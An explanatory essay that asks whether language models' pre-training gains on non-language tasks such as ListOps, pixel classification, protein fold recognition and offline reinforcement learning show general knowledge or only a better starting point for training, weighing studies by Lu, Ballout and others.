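# Does transfer from language pre-training to unrelated tasks show general intelligence?

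## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, mostly by predicting missing or upcoming words. With some further training, they can often do tasks that have nothing to do with text, such as sorting images, predicting the shapes of proteins or steering simulated robots. They often learn these tasks faster or better than networks with no training on text. In *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) further trained four language models (T5, BART, BERT and GPT-2, all small by present standards) on three non-language tasks. They reported higher scores than for networks that had not been trained on text. They wrote that these gains suggest training on language gives models "general knowledge", "bringing us a step closer to general AI".

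Transfer is a change in performance or learning speed on one task caused by earlier training on another. Transfer from English to French is unsurprising. The claim about general AI rests on far transfer, which is transfer between domains that share almost no visible content, such as English prose and protein sequences.

### Transformers, pre-training and fine-tuning

All four models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the base-size GPT-2), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the same GPT-2), each with two parts.

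The attention part moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on (in GPT-2, that token and the ones before it), converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax is the conversion into weights. The feedforward part is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, so tokens affect one another only through attention.

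Tokens can be words, pixels, amino acids, a robot's joint angles or any other data that can be arranged in a sequence. Each kind of data is a modality.

A transformer's computation depends on its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers in its layers. Training changes them in small steps that reduce the model's errors. The weights at the start of a round of training are its initialization. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only data from the task of interest. Pre-training is a large, earlier round of training on general data. Pre-training on text needs no human labels, because the correct answers are tokens in the text itself. GPT-2 learned to predict each token from the ones before it, and so to estimate the probability of a whole text as p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens.

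Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a particular task. When the new task has a different modality, the experimenter must decide how to feed in the data, and the two best-known studies chose differently. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, gave GPT-2 new input and output layers and kept its attention and feedforward weights fixed. They trained only the new layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors, which together made up less than 0.1 percent of the network for one image task. They called this a frozen pre-trained transformer. In such a model, all information exchanged between pixels passes through attention weights learned from text. Ballout and colleagues instead fed in pixels and digits as integers, using the vectors the model already had for those numbers as words. In their main experiments,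 they let all the weights change.

Much of the later argument depends on the term inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from fit to the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). For example, ten points on a straight line also lie on infinitely many wavy curves, so a learner needs an inductive bias to choose among them. One source of inductive bias is architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of convolutional networks, a common design for images, which combine neighbouring pixels and so favour solutions built from local patterns. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) counts the initial weights and the training procedure among the other sources.

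Everybody can agree that pre-training gives the next round of training a different initialization, and therefore a different inductive bias. The dispute is over whether the pre-trained weights contain knowledge that applies to many things, patterns that text happens to share with the new data, or merely numbers whose size and arrangement help training go smoothly.

### The test tasks

ListOps is a test of nested arithmetic on single digits. Nangia and Bowman introduced it in *ListOps* (2018) to find out whether a network can learn to parse, that is, to work out which parts of an expression belong together. Its four operations give the largest number in a list, the smallest, the median, and the last digit of the sum. In `[MAX 0 [MIN 1 4] 3 [SUM 2 7] ]`, the inner lists come first. The smaller of 1 and 4 is 1, and 2 plus 7 is 9, so the answer is the largest of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which is 9. Every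 answer is a single digit, so random guessing is right about one time in ten. Transfer studies mostly use a harder version, with expressions of up to 2,000 tokens, from *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for comparing transformer designs on long inputs.

The same benchmark supplies the image task. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Tay and colleagues removed the colour and laid the rows of each 32-by-32 picture end to end, so the model receives a sequence of 1,024 brightness values from 0 to 255. Vertically adjacent pixels are now 32 places apart, which the model has to learn from 50,000 training pictures. Scores on this flattened version are far below those on ordinary CIFAR-10, where the best systems pass 99 percent. Lu and colleagues also ran an easier version in which each token is a patch of four by four pixels.

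Remote homology detection is the task of recognizing distantly related proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its fold. Related proteins can keep the same fold long after their sequences have diverged. In *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) had models read the string and identify the fold from 1,195 possibilities. They kept entire evolutionary groups out of the training data so that a model could not succeed by matching near-copies. The training set has only about 12,000 examples, or roughly ten per fold. An accuracy of 10 percent is low compared with results on the other tasks, but random guessing would be right less than 0.1 percent of the time.

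The fourth task is control. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring reward, usually by trying them out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as learning only from a fixed record of earlier behaviour, with no new trials. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) tested whether text pre-training helps here. A transformer receives the record as a sequence of triples: the reward still to come, the state of the game or simulated body, and the action taken. If three successive actions earned 1, 0 and 2 points, the first entries of the three triples are 3, 2 and 2. The model learns to continue such sequences. An operator can then enter a high target reward, and the model supplies actions to match. The tests include four Atari games and three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper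 and Walker2d, which have to run, hop or walk. Scores for the simulated bodies are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100.

### The inference in five steps

Getting from a higher score on ListOps to a conclusion about general AI takes five steps:

1. The pre-trained model does better on the non-language task than a model without pre-training.
2. Pre-training causes the difference.
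3. The cause is something the model learned from language in particular.
4. What it learned is general.
5. That generality is general intelligence, or leads to it.

Even the finding that one model scores higher than another can be wrong. Scores vary with the random numbers that a run starts from, so a gap may disappear over repeated runs. It may also disappear once the model trained from scratch gets equally careful tuning of settings such as its learning rate. Tay and colleagues used fixed settings for their benchmark comparison and warned that more tuning might change how the models rank. Ballout and colleagues took their from-scratch scores for ListOps and flattened CIFAR-10 from that benchmark instead of training the comparison models themselves, so the warning matters for their results too.

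Even if the gap is reliable, something other than pre-training may have produced it, such as the network's size, input format or design. A matched control tests for this. It is a comparison model that differs only in the factor under study, which here means the same network trained on the same data from random initial weights. If the control does as well, the second step fails. Results on ListOps show how much design alone can change a score, without any pre-training on text. On the original, shorter version, Nangia and Bowman got at most 74.4 percent from a network that reads the expression from left to right, and 98.7 percent from a much narrower one that received the correct parse of each expression. *Ordered Memory* (2019) reports 99.9 percent for a network whose design lets it find the parse itself.

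If the control does worse than the pre-trained model, pre-training matters, but the text itself may not. Researchers can test this by replacing the text with other data, such as images, sequences from a simple computer program or the task's own inputs, and keeping everything else the same. If the gain remains, language was not necessary for it. Lu and colleagues tried this with images and with strings of random bits, and Reid and colleagues tried it with images. Equal scores are strong but not quite decisive evidence, since two kinds of data could raise the score in different ways.

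Language pre-training could also give a model a skill that is real and useful but narrow. Written text contains many things that open and must later close, such as quotation marks, brackets and subordinate clauses. A network that has learned to keep track of them has a head start on ListOps, but may have no advantage in making a simulated leg hop. Ballout and colleagues read the ListOps gain as a sign that their models had learned to reason about hierarchical data, which is a single skill. The fourth step would fail if gains appeared only on tasks that share some such feature with text. It would also be doubtful if every task drew on a different skill from pre-training, because a collection of separate skills is not a general ability.

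The last step depends partly on what the words mean, so no benchmark can settle it alone. Settling it requires a definition of general intelligence and a system that transfers widely but doesn't meet that definition, for instance because it needs enormous amounts of practice for every new skill. The phrase "a step closer" is also weaker than it sounds, because even a small amount of progress toward general intelligence would count.

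If any step fails, these gains stop counting as evidence that language models have general intelligence. The models might still have it, and there might be better evidence for it. Moderate doubts about each step also add up. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all five together about a 33 percent chance.

### How much a single gain can count for

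An observation supports one explanation over another only as far as the first made it more likely than the second did. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, puts a number on this:

odds after = odds before × P(gain | general knowledge) ÷ P(gain | only a better starting point)

Here P(gain | general knowledge) is the probability of seeing the gain if pre-training gave the model general knowledge. As an invented example, if a gain on ListOps is 90 percent likely given general knowledge and 80 percent likely given only a better starting point, then seeing it multiplies the odds of general knowledge over a better starting point by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. A reader who began at even odds would then give general knowledge a probability of about 53 percent. Even a large gain that is very likely given general knowledge is weak evidence for it if the gain is nearly as likely given only a better starting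 point.

Similar results add less evidence than their number suggests. Ten gains that each multiply the odds by 1.125 would together multiply them by about 3.2, but only if they are independent given either explanation, and gains from the same few models on the same few benchmarks are not. A single result can add more if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. A result with a 60 percent chance under general knowledge and a 10 percent chance under a better starting point would multiply the odds by 6, taking the same reader from even odds to about 86 percent. The ratio can also fall below 1, as it would if a matched control eliminated the gain or if a meaningless string of symbols produced the same gain as the text.

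## The case that the gains show general knowledge

To predict the next word of arbitrary text, a network has to track who did what, follow arguments, detect repetitions and track which brackets are still open. People who see general knowledge in the gains think this training gives a network ways of combining information that work on more than text. If they are right, a language model's inner layers should still be useful when an experimenter feeds them other kinds of data.

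Lu and colleagues hypothesized that attention layers trained on plentiful data, such as text, can learn features that are useful for any sequence, so they froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward weights. For CIFAR-10 images split into patches, they trained only about 106,000 of the network's 124 million weights: 7,680 in the output layer, 13,056 in the input layer, and the rest in the position vectors and in scaling factors that adjust the size of the numbers inside each layer.

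### Seven tasks for a frozen language model

Four of the seven tasks were ListOps, remote homology detection and the two versions of CIFAR-10. The other three were easier. In MNIST, the model classifies handwritten digits. In Bit XOR, it receives two strings of five bits and marks where they differ. In Bit Memory, it receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to fill in the hidden bits.

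Lu and colleagues' main finding was that the frozen language model roughly matched transformers trained in full on each task. It scored 38.4 percent against 38 on ListOps and 12.7 against 9 on homology, but fell behind on flattened CIFAR-10, with 38.6 against 42. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) soon attributed this result to untuned learning rates. Another of Lu and colleagues' comparisons gives better evidence about the effect of the text itself. They froze the same network with random weights and trained the same small parts. They also froze a copy pre-trained on Bit Memory, and a vision transformer, a similar network pre-trained on labelled photographs.

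| Source of the frozen weights | Bit Memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, flattened | Homology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 100% | 100% | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
| Random numbers | 75.8% | 100% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 36.1% | 9.3% |
| Bit Memory | 100% | 100% | 35.4% | 97.8% | 62.6% | 36.7% | 7.8% |
| Photographs | 100% | 100% | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 43.0% | 7.5% |

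Layers pre-trained on text beat layers with random weights on every task that the random layers did not already solve. On MNIST, the random layers did no better than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels, which gets about 92 percent accuracy. The text-trained layers made about a quarter as many errors.

The homology scores favour text the most. On this protein task, only pre-training on text beat random weights, while pre-training on bits or photographs did slightly worse. Pre-training on photographs gave the best scores on both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect, but on MNIST text was 0.2 points ahead. Lu and colleagues based each figure on a single run, so differences of about a point, such as that between text and photographs on ListOps, may be noise.

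Pre-training on text also reduced training time on some tasks. Both models reached 100 percent accuracy on Bit XOR, but the frozen language model needed about 500 training steps and the frozen random model about 20,000. On ListOps the numbers were roughly 2,000 and 6,000. The language model trained four times as fast on Bit Memory and MNIST and twice as fast on flattened CIFAR-10, but no faster on CIFAR-10 in patches or on homology.

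### Checks against other explanations

The transformer design may account for most of the gains. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze a random long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It scored 34.4 percent on CIFAR-10 in patches and 16.8 percent on ListOps, about half of what the random transformer scored. Adding more layers, shortcuts between layers and position vectors raised the LSTM to 43.5 percent on CIFAR-10 but did not improve its ListOps score. The frozen language model scored 33.8 points higher than the plain random LSTM on CIFAR-10, and 27.3 of those points come from switching to a transformer that has not been trained on text.

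Pre-training might also help only by leaving the weights at convenient sizes. GPT-2's weights start as random draws with a standard deviation of 0.02, and training changes that spread by different amounts in different layers. Lu and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer of the pre-trained model, then filled a new network with random numbers that had the same means and standard deviations. The new network kept the overall sizes of the pre-trained weights but none of the patterns they had formed.

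The new network recovered a surprising share of the gain from text on three tasks. It recovered about three quarters on ListOps (scoring 37.4 percent), nearly nine tenths on MNIST (97.2 percent) and half on homology (11.0 percent). But on CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary random weights, both in patches (56.5 percent) and on the flattened version. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change of initialization cannot reproduce the benefits of language pre-training, though they allowed that better initialization methods might.

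The CIFAR-10 results support that conclusion well. Two networks whose weights had the same average and spread in every layer scored 68.2 and 56.5 percent, so the arrangement of the weights must account for the difference. ListOps resembles language much more than photographs do, but the sizes of the weights explain most of the frozen model's gain on it. This makes it harder to credit that gain to reasoning.

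A test of depth gives the view more support. For ListOps, Lu and colleagues kept only the first few layers of the network and trained just the output layer and the scaling factors. With one layer, both the pre-trained and the random network scored 17 percent. With two layers, the pre-trained network scored 36 percent and the random one 16. With six, the pre-trained network scored 38 percent and the random one 35. When they trained only the output layer, a pre-trained network with twelve layers scored 33 percent, while random networks with twelve and twenty-four layers both scored 17. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that pre-trained layers "mix" information from different tokens more quickly. In these tests, they compared pre-trained networks only with ones that had ordinary random weights, so the sizes of the weights could again explain part of the difference.

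Lu and colleagues also examined the frozen model's attention. On Bit XOR, the first layer gave most weight to the two bits that the model had to compare. On Bit Memory, it gave most weight to the stored string that resembled the damaged one. A random network showed the same pattern on Bit XOR, but more weakly, and they found no easily interpretable patterns on the other five tasks.

Two of Lu and colleagues' results fit this view poorly. Frozen BERT matched GPT-2 on ListOps, with 38.3 percent, but T5 and Longformer, also pre-trained on text, scored 15.4 and 17.0 percent, about half the score of a GPT-2 with random weights. If text supplies general knowledge, it is odd that the benefit depends so heavily on which network was trained on it. Differences in design or training method might explain this, as Lu and colleagues say.

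The other result is that the advantage from pre-training on text didn't grow with model size. On CIFAR-10 images split into patches, the frozen language model scored 68.2 percent with the small GPT-2, 69.8 with the medium and 72.1 with the large. Random networks of the same sizes scored 61.7, 64.0 and 65.7. The advantage was therefore 6.5, 5.8 and 6.4 points, even though the larger models had learned more from their text.

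### What "universal computation" means

The study defines the "universal computation engines" of its title by "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities". This is much more modest than the title, which sounds like a claim about general intelligence. A representation here is the set of vectors that the network computes from an input. A network has this ability if, for many kinds of data, a small trained output layer can easily get the right answer from those vectors. The definition leaves out planning, learning from a handful of examples, and noticing that a problem is new. It is also unrelated to the universal computers of theoretical computer science, which can run any program.

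Lu and colleagues also stated their conclusion cautiously. In the published version, they suggest that the attention layers "may perform computation that is universal across modalities", and they name the small set of models and tasks as a limitation. In a summary for general readers, they call language a possible "good starting point for other tasks", which someone who rejects the idea of general knowledge could accept.

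Global workspace theory holds that specialized parts of the brain share information on a common "blackboard". Lu and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that a frozen language model might be such a blackboard, since some researchers think language is a good medium for conscious planning. They don't test this in their experiments.

### From higher scores to "general knowledge"

Ballout and colleagues concluded that the gains show general knowledge. When they fine-tuned all the weights of T5, it scored 64.2 percent on ListOps, compared with 37.3 percent for the best of ten transformers trained from scratch in the Long Range Arena benchmark. On flattened CIFAR-10, T5 scored 58.5 percent and the best of the ten scored 44.2 percent. These gains are far larger than those Lu and colleagues found.

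T5's results might only reflect a design that suits such tasks, so the study also tested BERT, GPT-2 and BART, which differ in design and in how they learn from text. BERT processes the whole sequence at once, GPT-2 uses only what came before, and BART combines the two. On a version of ListOps with 200 to 500 tokens, T5, BERT and BART scored between 62.5 and 65.4 percent, while GPT-2 scored 43.2. On flattened CIFAR-10, all four scored between 57.5 and 62.1 percent. The pre-trained models averaged 58.7 percent on ListOps and 60.2 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.0 and 41.0 for the models trained from scratch. They also beat the best from-scratch model, which is a harder test because the from-scratch averages include some weak designs.

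Ballout and colleagues first write that the improvement "could be attributed to the fact that the model acquired general knowledge". They argue that the models must have acquired "reasoning on hierarchical data" from text, because ListOps is hierarchical. They also argue that T5 must have been able to "map the learned relation between words to relation between pixels", because flattened CIFAR-10 requires a model to relate distant pixels. They infer "implicit general reasoning" from these two skills. After comparing the four models, they note that "the common factor was pre-training on language" and repeat that such pre-training is a step toward general AI.

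The inference from the two skills to general reasoning has the least support. Parsing brackets and relating pixels could be two separate abilities. The experiments measure only accuracy after fine-tuning, so the skills are named after what each dataset's designers wanted to test. Ballout and colleagues use "general AI" to mean a system that can solve diverse problems without being built for one of them, but fine-tuning T5 on ListOps and, separately, on photographs produces two specialized models from the same pre-trained one.

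T5-Small has 60 million weights and T5-Base has 220 million, yet the small model was only about one point worse on each task. Ballout and colleagues concluded that a fairly small model can pick up similar general knowledge, and also suggested that the datasets are too small to reward a larger network. Either could be true, but if knowledge of the world produced the gains, one would expect the larger model, which has much more of it, to lead by a wider margin.

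Scores depended heavily on the input vectors. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2 with a new, random input layer, it scored 21.0 percent on flattened CIFAR-10. Ballout and colleagues kept the vectors GPT-2 had already learned for numbers in text, and it scored 62.0 percent. The gap was similar for frozen T5 models on ListOps, which scored 15.4 percent with a new input layer, and 54.1 percent with the learned vectors and about 2 percent of the weights trained. Ballout and colleagues see this as evidence that what a model learns about words is useful elsewhere.

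The gap may be evidence of something more specific. A model trained on a lot of text has probably learned that 7 is close to 8 and far from 200, and brightness values and ListOps digits are both numbers. That would be real knowledge from language, and it would transfer, but it is much narrower than general reasoning. Learning rates may also have differed between the two studies, so the input vectors might not explain the whole gap.

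### Looking inside a fine-tuned BERT

In a companion study, *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) examined whether BERT handles ListOps hierarchically. They fine-tuned it on 98,000 expressions of 200 to 400 tokens and inspected the attention weights layer by layer. In the first four layers, tokens mostly attended to their neighbours. In layers 5 and 6, the digits inside each list attended to that list's operator, so the lists became visible as blocks. By layer 10, most of the attention often went to the answers of the inner lists.

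Ballout and colleagues give the example `[FIRST 2 3 [MAX 1 5 6 1 2] 0 [MIN 1 0 2]]`, where FIRST means "take the first element". A person would replace the inner lists with 6 and 0, which leaves `[FIRST 2 3 6 0 0]`, and then answer 2. The most attended tokens in layer 10 were exactly 2, 3, 6, 0 and 0, with 2 getting the most attention. They admit that the pattern isn't always this clean.

The researchers reasoned that a model with a real method should cope with longer expressions than it trained on, so they trained BERT on expressions of 20 to 50 tokens. It scored 68.0 percent on new expressions of that length, 47.2 percent at 50 to 200 tokens and 30.1 percent at 200 to 400. With only easy operators, such as FIRST and MAX, it scored 99.9, 76.1 and 52.5 percent at the same lengths. All these scores are well above the 10 percent expected from guessing, but a model that had fully learned the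 procedure would not lose half its accuracy on longer inputs. BERT also failed to master the operation that takes the last digit of a sum.

This is the most direct evidence that a language model can solve ListOps by working through each problem's structure. It is much weaker evidence about where that method came from, because the BERT under study was trained on both text and tens of thousands of worked ListOps examples. A BERT trained on ListOps from scratch might learn the same method, and analyzing one in the same way would help to settle the question.

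### Newer and larger experiments

Later work gives the view better evidence on images. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained the same networks under the same conditions with and without language pre-training, and updated all the weights. With pre-training, GPT-2 scored 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-10, 2.4 higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 higher on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion weights, gained 9.7, 15.4 and 3.7 points on the same datasets.

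Luo and Shen call the benefit an inductive bias, and one of their tests supports this more cautious term. They gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, so a network could do well in training only by memorizing them. The pre-trained GPT-2 reached 93.9 percent accuracy on its training pictures, while the one without pre-training reached 34.2 percent. Knowledge about ships or frogs can't help with random labels, so at least some of the benefit must come from pre-trained networks being easier to train.

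*Better Together* (2025) reports a similar gain on ImageNet when an image classifier starts with BERT's weights, whether or not those weights are then frozen. It attributes the gain to the "semantic knowledge" in the language model, which it says gives an image model a good initialization because text and images reflect the same facts about the world. The gain fits this explanation, but it would look the same if BERT's weights were merely easy to train.

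Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a more telling test in *Learning to See Before Seeing* by varying what the text was about. They trained language models with three billion weights on equal amounts of text in different mixtures. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a network that had already learned to turn pictures into vectors, and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. Text that describes how things look helped, but a small amount was enough. Code, mathematics and science kept helping until they made up about three quarters of the mixture.

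In one series of eleven mixtures, the average score on visual questions rose from 32.4 to 33.4 percent as the share of reasoning text grew, while the score on text-only questions fell from 53.0 to 52.1. The changes are small and come from runs with a single random seed. Still, better overall language ability can't explain the visual gain, because the text-only score fell. Reasoning text also improved performance on the visual tasks that need the most reasoning when tested with three different vision encoders. Han and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability is "transferable and universally applicable" to visual problems, and they hypothesize that it does not depend on modality at all.

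This is probably the best case for general knowledge so far, but the transfer is less distant than transfer to proteins or flattened pixels, because the questions are in words and the vision encoder has already done much of the visual processing. The same study found that the benefit comes in at least two parts. Across 105 models, scores on two groups of tasks that mainly need perception were moderately correlated (0.37), as were scores on two groups that need more reasoning (0.33). Perception scores had almost no correlation with reasoning scores. If text gave models one general ability, scores on all four groups should have risen and fallen together.

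*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses the strongest wording, calling language "a universal booster for all visual tasks". The supporting experiment held image data at 50 billion tokens and added 0 to 200 billion tokens of text. Every group of visual tests improved with more text. However, the models given more text also had more training in total, and some of the largest relative gains were on tests of knowledge and of reading charts and text in images, where we would expect text training to help.

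### Two arguments from outside the laboratory

Numendil (2022) gives the plainest version of the argument in a short forum post, *Transformer language models are doing something more general*. Numendil starts from Lu and colleagues' results and from Reid and colleagues' finding that text pre-training can help with offline reinforcement learning. In this argument, a prior is anything a model brings to a task before it sees the data. Numendil reasons that text can help with another modality only if some priors suit both, and infers that such priors exist because text does help.

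Numendil then adds two guesses, labelled "speculative". The first is that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of possible weights, whatever their task. The second is that when a model is trained from scratch, most of the training steps go toward reaching that region and few toward learning the task. If both are true, a much smaller and more efficient design should be possible. Numendil finds this plausible because children learn to speak without reading terabytes of text, and because the human genome is too small to hold complicated innate knowledge.

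The first inference is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Weights of a convenient size are a prior that suits both text and images, but nobody would call them knowledge. The two guesses are a good description of a better starting point. Lu and colleagues' step counts can't test them, because the random network in that comparison was frozen and its weights could never reach the region in question.

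Commenters on the post raised other doubts. DanArmak pointed out that whatever transfers can't be unique to language, and that the more specific a feature is to language, the less likely it is to help elsewhere. On this reading, language is where people first happened to build good enough models. The commenter zoop objected that storing knowledge more compactly doesn't necessarily let a model learn it from less data. Hastings distinguished the slow learning that changes a model's weights from the quick learning a finished model does from about five examples in its prompt. Hastings thought the important question was whether quick learning works on tasks unlike anything in the training data.

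*Just Ask for Generalization*, an essay by the robotics researcher Eric Jang (2021), argues that large amounts of varied data improve generalization more than clever model design does. The essay is mostly about reinforcement learning. It proposes training a model to imitate all kinds of behaviour, good and bad, each with a description of how well it went, and then asking the model for very good behaviour, instead of searching for the best behaviour directly. This supports the broader idea that variety produces generality, but the essay doesn't address transfer from text to other modalities.

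Two months later, Jang (2021) proposed in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* that "the structure of language is the structure of generalization". Someone who knows "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" can understand "Bob ran home". A robot that stacks blocks in arrangements it has never seen is also recombining familiar parts, as is a vision model that knows green grass and red apples and can make sense of red grass. A language model gets an enormous amount of training in recombination, so Jang suggests that engineers could "bolt" its ability onto systems that see or move. Lu and colleagues' result excited Jang because it raised the possibility of making other systems generalize better just by adding more text.

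Jang's idea is appealing and would explain why language in particular should help. But Lu and colleagues mostly tested new examples of the same kind as the training examples, not the recombination Jang has in mind. Jang also cites a robot that carried out instructions it had not trained on, such as placing a bottle in a tray. But a language model encoded each instruction sentence for the robot, so language was part of the task.

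Jang also predicted, with 70 percent confidence, that by December 2026 a leading model on a vision benchmark without natural language, such as ImageNet, would use knowledge from internet-scale text. That would show text is useful for vision. It wouldn't show whether the model gained knowledge from the text or just a good initialization, because Jang counts any model that reuses an existing language model.

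### What the view predicts

If the gains come from general knowledge, the meaning of the pre-training text should matter a great deal. With the amount of text and the training method fixed, a model trained on coherent explanations should then learn ListOps or protein folds better than one trained on the same words in scrambled order. If pre-training only provides a better starting point, meaning should hardly matter, as long as the weights end up with similar sizes and a similar arrangement. Han and colleagues' results with different mixtures give some support to the first prediction for questions about pictures.

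But scrambling also destroys grammar, so it can't rule out the idea that text helps because it shares patterns with other data. Testing that idea would require sequences with the nesting and repetition of language but no meaning. Such sequences should help about as much as text if shared patterns are enough. If the gains come from general knowledge, text should help clearly more than these sequences do, and it should also help on tasks that have no visible nesting or grammar.

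The view also implies that a model that got more general knowledge from its text should do better on all the tasks, at least among models of similar design. Ballout and colleagues' four models don't show this pattern. BERT beat GPT-2 by 20 points on ListOps but lost to it by 4.5 on flattened CIFAR-10. These two models differ in how they read a sequence, which could account for the reversal. A cleaner test would be to train several copies of one design on texts of different quality and check whether the copy that gains most on ListOps also gains most on photographs and proteins.

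## The case that pre-training only gives a better starting point

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a model's weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The initial weights affect both how quickly the error falls and which weights training ends with. Pre-training on text may therefore help with photographs or proteins simply because it produces weights from which gradient descent works well, even if those weights contain nothing relevant to either.

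Most of the direct evidence for this explanation comes from networks pre-trained on photographs and then tested on other pictures. It shows what a starting point can do, but applying it to text requires assuming that language pre-training works in a similar way.

### How a starting point acts as an inductive bias

A linear model shows the effect exactly. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction for an input x is θ·x, where θ is the list of weights. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the correct answers in a list y. Gradient descent on half the squared error, ½‖Xθ − y‖², changes θ at each step by

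−η Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

where η is the step size. Whatever the errors are, this change is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training never alters the part of θ that is perpendicular to all of them. With more weights than examples there is always such a part, and if any θ fits the examples perfectly, infinitely many do. Given small enough steps, gradient descent then ends at

θ₀ + X⁺(y − Xθ₀)

where θ₀ is the start and X⁺, the pseudoinverse of X, converts the initial errors into the smallest change of weights that removes them. Among all the perfect fits, training finds the one nearest to the start.

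Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. A model that starts with weights (0, 0) has an error of 2, and X⁺ is (½, ½), so training moves its weights to (1, 1). A model that starts at (2, 0) already gives the right answer, so training changes nothing. Both models fit the training example, but for the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.

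Which start is better depends on the task. The start at (2, 0) is ideal if the answer is always twice the first number, and the start at (0, 0) is better if the answer is the sum of the two. A second example, with input (1, 0) and answer 2, removes the difference, because both starts then lead to (2, 0). A good starting point substitutes for a certain number of examples, so it should matter less as the training set grows.

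Something similar holds for very wide deep networks, even though they are not linear. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) derives a formula for the error of such a network during fine-tuning, and the formula depends on the network's predictions before fine-tuning.

### Weights of a convenient size

In the example above, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2η, where 2 is the squared length of the input. With η = 0.25, the error halves at each step. If the input were (10, 10), the factor would be 1 − 200η = −49, and the error would grow 49-fold at each step. In a deep network, each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so badly scaled weights in one layer can disrupt training in the next.

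*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) reports a difference of this kind in image networks. A gradient step reduced the error mildly and predictably when the network started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, but could change it drastically when the network started from random weights.

In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from scale alone. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them to spot diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random eye that needs referral above a random eye that does not. With the full set of about 250,000 training images, pre-training hardly affected the final score. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.7 percent with pre-training and 96.4 percent without, and four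 smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points.

Pre-training did speed up learning and improve the score when images were scarce. To separate the effect of the weights' scale from that of the learned features, Raghu and colleagues filled each layer of a new ResNet-50 with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the weights in the matching pre-trained layer. The new network therefore started with none of the visual features learned in pre-training.

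| Starting weights of ResNet-50 | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Random, with the pre-trained mean and variance | not reported | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary random | 92.2% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

With 10,000 images, scale alone recovered about three quarters of the gain. It also made training much faster. The advantage of pre-training shrank from 2.4 points to 0.1 as the number of images grew, which is what we would expect from the linear example. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points in the last two columns are too small to interpret.

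Raghu and colleagues also filled the network's first layer with stripe detectors generated from a mathematical formula and left the other layers random. Training sped up as much as it did with the pre-trained first layer. So even the part of the benefit that depended on visual features didn't always require pre-training.

Transformers, the type of network used in language models, may be different. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison with more networks and datasets. On chest X-rays and tissue images, ResNet-50 gained little from pre-training, and most of that gain came from the statistics of the weights. A vision transformer called DeiT gained a great deal on both datasets, all of it from the particular pre-trained weights.

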